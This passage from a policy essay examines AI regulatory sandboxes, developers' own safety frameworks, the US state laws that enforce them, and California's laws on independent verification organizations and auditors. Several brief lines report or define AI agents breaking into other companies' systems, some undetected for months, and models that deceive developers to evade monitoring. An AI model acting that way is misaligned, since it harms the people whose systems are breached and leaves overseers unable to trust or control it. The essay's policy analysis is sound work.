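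The choice of participants also determines what regulators can learn. *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper that used official documents to compare 16 AI-related sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. Learning for regulators was a stated aim of all 16 sandboxes, and benefit to society was a factor in choosing participants in 13 of them. Yet businesses were the largest group in every scheme that published its participants, including those open to other organisations. No scheme explicitly admitted individuals or informal groups.

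Generative AI makes this more important, because a volunteer group or a single programmer can now build what once required a company. Such people may lack the lawyers and time needed to apply, or may never hear of the scheme. Ganesh and colleagues propose choosing projects by their characteristics instead of by the type of organisation, and helping participants develop compliance skills during the trial.

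A harder problem is that sandboxes are voluntary. The companies that enter are willing to let a regulator watch and are probably more careful than those that stay away. A rule that works for them may fail with a reckless company, so regulators would need to combine what they learn in the sandbox with complaints, inspections and incident reports from the rest of the market. The participants also don't include the people on whom companies test their products. *Testbed Europe* argues that the AI Act decides whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty of new technology. In most sandboxes, the people who bear that uncertainty are not the ones whose knowledge counts.

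### The four questions

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Parliament and the governments wrote the EU's framework, but each authority agrees the plan for a trial with the company concerned. Utah's legislature likewise authorised officials to negotiate exemptions. The MHRA tested products under existing law. The SANDBOX Act would let a White House office decide which federal rules a company must follow.
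2. What information comes back, and who sees it? Supervisors see the most, though in the Airlock they relied on tests that the companies ran. EU exit reports stay private unless both sides agree to publish, while annual reports or abstracts are public. The MHRA published its candidates' reports and a summary of the evaluation.
3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? Officials can relax a rule for one participant by agreement, without a vote. Changing it for everyone takes guidance, regulations or legislation, and nobody has to act on what a sandbox recommends. Britain did change its rules on software updates, but probably not because of the Airlock.
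4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? EU authorities can stop a dangerous trial, and a company that ignores its plan loses its protection from fines. One that follows the plan and still causes harm pays compensation but no fine under the AI Act. In Utah, the answer depends on whether the state has fixed in advance which results would restore the physician's approval.

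## Developers' own safety frameworks and the state laws that enforce them

In a sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on the conditions of a trial, but American states leave most of the conditions for frontier models to the developer. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, as signatories of the EU's Code do. California can penalise a developer that breaks its framework, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will let them do the same. But a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

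### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then promises. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous (a "capability threshold") and tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer must add the safeguards it promised.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical or biological weapon. The second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could lead to a catastrophe. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

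For models that could help a beginner make a weapon, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous questions and answers, checks on trusted users who need an exemption, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also promises security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, which the EU's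 AI Office told developers to use only in exceptional circumstances.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, works in a similar way. The April 2025 version sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both frameworks allow the companies to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt the measures only if others adopted similar ones.

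At all three companies, the people who write the rule also run or commission the tests, interpret the results and approve changes to it. Anthropic's board must approve any revision after consulting the trust. This is a real check on the chief executive, but nobody outside the company can vote on the changes.

### What Anthropic changed, and when

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. Many of the changes were small clarifications, but three had a larger effect on what the company had to do.

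Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late, had run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one field to provide the safety margin the policy required (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. It released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later.

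Anthropic itself found the breach, judged it minor and then doubled the time limit it had missed, and no outsider had the power to reject the change. The change may well have been right, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing these lapses when no law required it.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make weapons. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little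 to it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's analysis may be correct, but because of the timing, outsiders could not tell whether the company had changed the standard because of the analysis or because its security was not ready.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It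 now promises to delay a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The rewrite therefore came shortly before the higher levels seemed likely to apply. Anthropic made the change openly and said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

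In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI prefers honesty about a company's limits to promises the company would not keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Small changes in a definition can matter too. Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research staff for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If more computing power and better algorithms normally improve models ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

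In July 2026 Anthropic specified that AI crosses the threshold only if it pushes progress above its earlier pace. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not show. That aim is sensible, but the definition also helps determine when Anthropic must submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside reviewers.

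### The case for letting developers correct themselves

Developers defend themselves by saying that their early commitments were guesses. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chatbots, and it had to describe safeguards for systems several generations away. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reports that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and by the time a laboratory trial produces results, more powerful models are available.

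Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have redefined its future safety levels to make them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having them. It also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

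Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes. The company built better filters because it had to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, describes their first goal as making developers work urgently on safeguards. A promise can achieve that even if the company later has to change it, as long as the staff believe they will have to keep it.

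This is a good case for revising the rules. A company that kept running a useless test because it had once promised to would waste its safety staff's time. Experimentalists would expect such a rule to change, but they would also expect other people with relevant knowledge to compare the results and question the reasons for the change. Anthropic's difficulties are not a reason for it to decide alone, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

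Anthropic has given outsiders a somewhat larger role. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is required only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release.

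Anthropic also promises a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its own procedures. Its policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the required people signed a report but not that its contents were correct.

### What California requires

California was the first state to give these frameworks legal force, through its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

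California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law does not specify how low a threshold must be or which safeguards are good enough. The legislature noted that major developers already published such documents voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. California thus turned an industry practice into a legal duty, much as American judges came to treat employers' own complaints offices as evidence of compliance with discrimination law.

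The main duties are as follows:

- **Review.** A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **New models.** By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These stay confidential.
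- **Incidents.** Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- **Honesty.** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

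The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in by AI agents to another company's computers, like the one by OpenAI's agents in 2026, might therefore not count unless it met the conditions on deception.

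SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. These rules could reveal information that a company would leave out of its framework or risk summaries. They do not specifically protect an employee who goes to the press.

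Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU's AI Act. A single penalty would have little financial effect on larger companies, though a lawsuit could damage their reputation.

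From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies and others. Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations, which keeps the decision with elected representatives. The review deals with who the law covers, and does not require anyone to compare the frameworks and work out which safeguards succeed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies.

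A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a rule that the regulated company has written. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. To bring a case, the attorney general would have to show what the requirement meant, and OpenAI could avoid the same dispute over its next model by rewriting it.

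### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Both use California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and both require developers to publish a framework, review it yearly, and give reasons for material changes within 30 days.

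| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
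| Yearly official recommendations | On three definitions | On any part of the law | On any part of the law |

BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the penalties for New York, and Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists those for Illinois. The New York law also requires large developers to contribute to the cost of their supervision, which could help the state hire people who can question a developer's safety framework.

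The RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that the governor's final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have been accountable for that risk regardless of what their own frameworks allowed. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the ban with duties close to California's, though developers must describe their practices "in detail".

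California also dropped a proposed requirement for yearly outside audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have started them in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement that starts earlier. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

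TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The concern is reasonable if auditors have to interpret vague promises, but developers could reduce the problem by writing clearer ones. The auditor's main task is also to check compliance, which is less subjective than judging whether a model is safe enough.

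Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This minor provision could help outsiders compare companies, although it does not require them to run the same tests.

### The reward for modest promises

All three laws are stricter about breaking a framework than about weakening it. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until outside experts have spent 100 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. Another promises to take "appropriate measures" after considering expert advice. If both release a model after 40 hours of testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework, which gives it a reason to make a vaguer promise next time.

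*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also argues that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate and that developers can revise their safety commitments at will.

The duty to explain changes limits this a little, because a company that drops a safeguard must give a public reason, which journalists, employees and competitors can criticize. But DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define a "material modification", and the law does not require anyone to approve the reason. A developer could also change its framework, release a model under the new rules, and publish the change and its justification up to 30 days later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and commits the company to publishing a new version by the day it takes effect.

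The list of compulsory subjects also sets a minimum for what a framework must cover. A developer cannot legally delete its section on stolen models, for example, but it can replace a demanding test in that section with an easy one. The ban on false statements would apply to a company that secretly stopped running the test while claiming to follow its framework, but not to one that openly dropped it.

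New York may be able to go further, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could demand more specific thresholds and better reasons for changes. If it tried to set a minimum level of safety, developers would probably argue that the legislature had given it no such power. In Illinois, a yearly audit would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but an auditor must report that a company complied if it followed its framework, even a weak one.

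Developers can also limit their legal exposure by keeping their most ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate compliance framework for laws such as SB 53. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI issued its own Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three state laws, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill.

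It is useful for a company to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework that the state enforces, because states define catastrophic risk differently from the companies. But this means a company can depart from its voluntary policy without violating the enforceable framework. The attorney general might still have a case if the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

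ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards and never let the level of safety fall from one review to the next. The regulator could loosen technical requirements if better methods provided the same protection. The rule would stop developers from abandoning a safeguard because it was inconvenient. But Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that the regulator would often be unsure whether a change had raised or lowered the level of safety. A rule against any apparent weakening could also stop developers from correcting early mistakes.

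As a more limited remedy, a state could require a developer to judge each model by the framework in force when it began testing that model, unless an independent reviewer approved an exception. The developer could still correct a bad rule, but it would not benefit immediately from a correction made days before a launch. Under this requirement, Anthropic would have needed a reviewer's approval to apply its May 2025 change to Claude Opus 4.

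### Access and delay without a legal duty

Some of the most significant recent changes were voluntary. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. None of the three state laws gives evaluators such access. California only requires developers to describe how they use third parties and to report the extent of evaluators' involvement, while Illinois will give auditors access to the documents they need to check compliance.

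Evaluators who have permanent access and work alongside a developer's staff may notice a weak test while there is still time to repeat it, whereas yearly auditors would read about it in a finished report. The value of this access depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they may publish what they find, and whether the company can remove them. If a developer wrote a promise of permanent access into its legally required framework, California could penalise it for shutting the evaluators out, at least until the developer changed the framework.

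On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller research projects continued.

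No state law required the delay. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause even when its policy did not require it to. The announcement did fairly well by the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for claims of control, because it included a named decision-maker, a date, a number and a stop that the company actually used.

The practical effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause could still be worthwhile if Anthropic fixed a serious weakness during it, but outsiders will find that hard to judge unless the company publishes what it wanted to improve and whether it succeeded. Anthropic can also end the pause at any time, and an evaluator who thought six weeks was too short could not extend it.

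### The four questions

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Each developer writes its own framework. State legislatures chose the subjects it must cover and made following it a legal duty, but left the developer to set the thresholds and safeguards.
2. What information comes back, and who sees it? The public sees frameworks, reasons for material changes and summaries of tests, with redactions. State officials also receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois will add audit reports. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may see much more, on terms the companies set.
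3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? The developer can change its framework at any time and must explain a material change within 30 days. Changing the statutory duties takes a vote of the legislature, though New York's new office can add regulations. Congress could also override the state laws.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of its own framework. A developer that keeps a weak promise faces no penalty under these laws for the harm that follows, although a victim may be able to sue under other laws.

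## California's independent verification organizations

Developers that write their own safety frameworks usually also choose the outsiders who check them. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about those outsiders. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) sets out how a state agency is to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) requires AI auditors to register with the state. Neither law requires developers to have their models audited. The original version of SB 813 went much further. It would have had private bodies set safety standards and given developers that met them protection from lawsuits.

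### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects the company and charges a fee. Competition should lead to better and cheaper methods, and private bodies can pay engineers more than a government agency can.

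Competition also gives private regulators a reason to be lenient, because companies may choose the one that requires less of them. Hadfield and Clark relied on licensing to prevent this. The government would check whether the companies under each regulator achieved the required results, and would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short. This could work for car accidents, which officials can count, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes that are too rare to count. Officials would instead have to judge the private regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

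In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It replaced the duty to join a private body with a reward for joining, which was protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing a developer's models. The private body could withdraw that protection from a developer that broke its rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations. Victims of misuse would lose out, because they could no longer sue the developer, the defendant most likely to have money.

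### A certificate as a defence in court

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a scheme close to Ball's. California's Attorney General would designate at least one "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO). Each applicant would submit a plan for testing and certifying AI, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The Attorney General could not modify the plan. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would protect the defendant from liability except for intentional misconduct.

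The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, severely criticised this protection. In one example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not sue the company or the developer. The MRO that certified the software would at worst lose its designation.

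The staff also expected a race to the bottom, with MROs lowering their standards to attract clients. To detect this, the Attorney General would have relied largely on the MROs' annual reports and their audits of themselves. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an MRO and thought that only a handful of organisations could qualify, which would have left few competitors in a scheme that depended on competition.

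Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, argued that the protection was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A developer could cite its compliance with a good MRO's standard in its defense, but the group argued that meeting a poor standard should not let it escape liability. Three advocacy groups added that companies make products safe partly to avoid paying for injuries. They wanted the state to regulate AI developers directly, as it does makers of other dangerous products.

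A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up and that independent experts could update standards while still answering to the government. This is a good argument for using private expertise, but it does not justify giving developers legal protection in return.

After McNerney agreed to weaken the protection and let the Attorney General write rules on conflicts of interest, the committee approved the bill 10–0. The legislature rewrote it several more times, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

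| Version | Who designates the private bodies | What they do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify AI under their own plans | A certificate defeats any claim except one for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General, under new regulations | Certify models and applications | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the victim can present evidence against this |
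| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models, and withdraw certificates | None |
| Assembly versions, 2026 | At first a commission, then a state agency | At first judge whether AI far exceeds minimum standards, then assess its risks | None at first, then an audit counts as evidence |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

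The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). By then the bill had lost its main attraction for developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records a complaint from TechNet, the technology industry group that later objected to the audits in Illinois, that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had opposed the earlier version too, but it was right about the incentives. SB 813 no longer had the legal duty that Hadfield and Clark relied on to bring in customers, or the legal protection that Ball relied on instead.

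The Assembly removed most of what remained of the bill. At one point, the bill would have required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding set for advanced safety. Its criteria included whether an AI system had reached an appropriate level of risk. The final law does not include a commission, certificates or a state standard for how safe a model should be.

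### What the final laws require

SB 813 has the Government Operations Agency decide what an IVO must be able to do. The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants also propose their own tests, measures and methods. This freedom is the main surviving piece of the regulatory market, because two IVOs could assess the same danger differently and the better method might spread.

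The agency must also write a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. It must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that raises doubts about the IVO's integrity or competence. The 2025 bill would also have allowed removal if technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete or if a model it had certified had caused significant harm. The agency could probably treat either as a sign of incompetence, but the final law does not specifically require it to consider them. The bill would also have made every designation expire after three years, whereas the final law sets no term.

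The agency must "regularly" review its criteria and revise them to reflect changes in the law, the technology, industry standards and best practice. An earlier version of the bill required a review at least once a year. Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, so officials can compare how IVOs work. But SB 813 does not require IVOs to report what they found in any model. Officials may therefore not learn which of two tests detected more problems, and an experimentalist would want to know that before revising the criteria.

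AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, the main rules for auditors are as follows:

- **Registration.** Auditors list their services, their certifications and the laws they audit against, and describe their procedures with reference to recognised standards. They must report important changes within 90 days.
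- **Independence.** Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.
- **Reports.** Each report must state its scope, results and limitations, propose remedies for any deficiencies, and describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards. Auditors keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
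- **Enforcement.** The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

These rules mainly concern procedural accountability. As in Illinois, a developer could pass an audit by following a weak safety framework, and readers might then mistake the report for evidence about the model itself. SB 813 partly avoids this problem because IVOs are supposed to have special expertise in assessing risks. The law also lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law.

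An audit now has a modest effect on liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury could treat a careful audit as evidence that the developer acted reasonably, or give it little weight because the auditor never tested the ability that caused the harm. An audit could even hurt a developer that had ignored its warnings. This is close to what the consumer lawyers wanted in 2025. It is unclear which standards count, because the agency no longer writes any and only has to identify existing ones when it sets criteria for IVOs.

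Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Task | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend stronger safety laws | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
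| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Neither the law nor the order sets a deadline for the agency to designate the first IVO. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will be responsible for the two deadlines that year. Becerra could cancel the order, in which case the later dates in the laws would apply.

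### Who guards the auditors

Under SB 813, a developer may pay the IVO that assesses it a reasonable market rate that does not depend on the result. An IVO that earns $6 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer would therefore still receive this year's fee after a damning report, but the developer could hire someone else next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

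Credit-rating agencies worked under similar pressure before 2008. They grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and since the 1970s most of their income has come from the borrowers. Banks that turned mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. An agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. Three agencies dominated the market, and financial regulations relied on their grades, so investors needed a rating even if they doubted it. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded. SB 813 removes one of these incentives by banning fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still approach several IVOs and choose the one whose methods look easiest. IVOs will have less legal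 influence than the rating agencies had, because no California law makes anyone rely on their findings.

The shortage of qualified evaluators makes it harder to discipline an IVO. If California had only three IVOs, the agency would hesitate to suspend one, because the other two might not have enough specialists to take over its work. Strict independence rules reduce the supply further, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that makes them. AB 1405's 12-month rule is a reasonable compromise, since it bars former employees only from auditing work they were responsible for, so a developer's former head of safety testing could audit a competitor immediately.

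Auditors also need access. To assess a dangerous ability, they may have to test the model without its usual filters, read internal results and question the staff who produced them. SB 813 gives an IVO no right to any of this, so the developer decides in contract negotiations what the IVO will see. An IVO can refuse a job or state in its report that it saw too little, but a developer that objects can look for another auditor or go without one.

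The public will be able to read the agency's criteria, the register of auditors and a notice that the state does not endorse any AI system. An IVO may remove information from its annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These limits are fair, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make weapons could be dangerous. But SB 813 does not require anyone to publish even a summary of an IVO's findings on a particular model, so outsiders may know which methods an IVO favours but not which developers it has criticised.

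Private funding or a different way of choosing auditors might help more than further independence rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators the companies select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse paid them, evaluators would be less likely to lose their next job for writing a critical report.

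### How much "multistakeholder" meant

The 2025 bill did not require an MRO to be multistakeholder in the usual sense, with control shared among companies, civil society, experts and sometimes governments. It defined an MRO as an organisation that the Attorney General had designated as one, and reserved no seats for workers, consumers or anyone else. It would have required each MRO to conduct its own annual review of its board's composition and of civil society's role in its work. A private company with a board of investors could apparently have qualified if it had a good plan and was independent of the AI industry.

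TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had the opposite worry, that the independence requirement would exclude people who knew how to apply safety rules in real products. The January 2026 version dropped the name and listed a "multistakeholder partnership" as one of several kinds of organisation that could become an IVO.

Control would have been more fully shared in the state commission. The January version barred commission members from working for AI companies or directly owning shares in them. A later version instead reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The other five were for an academic, an accountant, the Attorney General, and representatives of civil society and workers. These groups would have voted on the standards, but the Assembly deleted the commission.

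The final law sets no rules for who sits on an IVO's board. It requires the agency to hold working groups on its criteria, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". Engineers from rival companies may expose weaknesses in one another's methods, or they may agree on criteria that suit all their employers. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, which gives legislators some chance to notice if the criteria favour the companies.

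### Supporters and opponents

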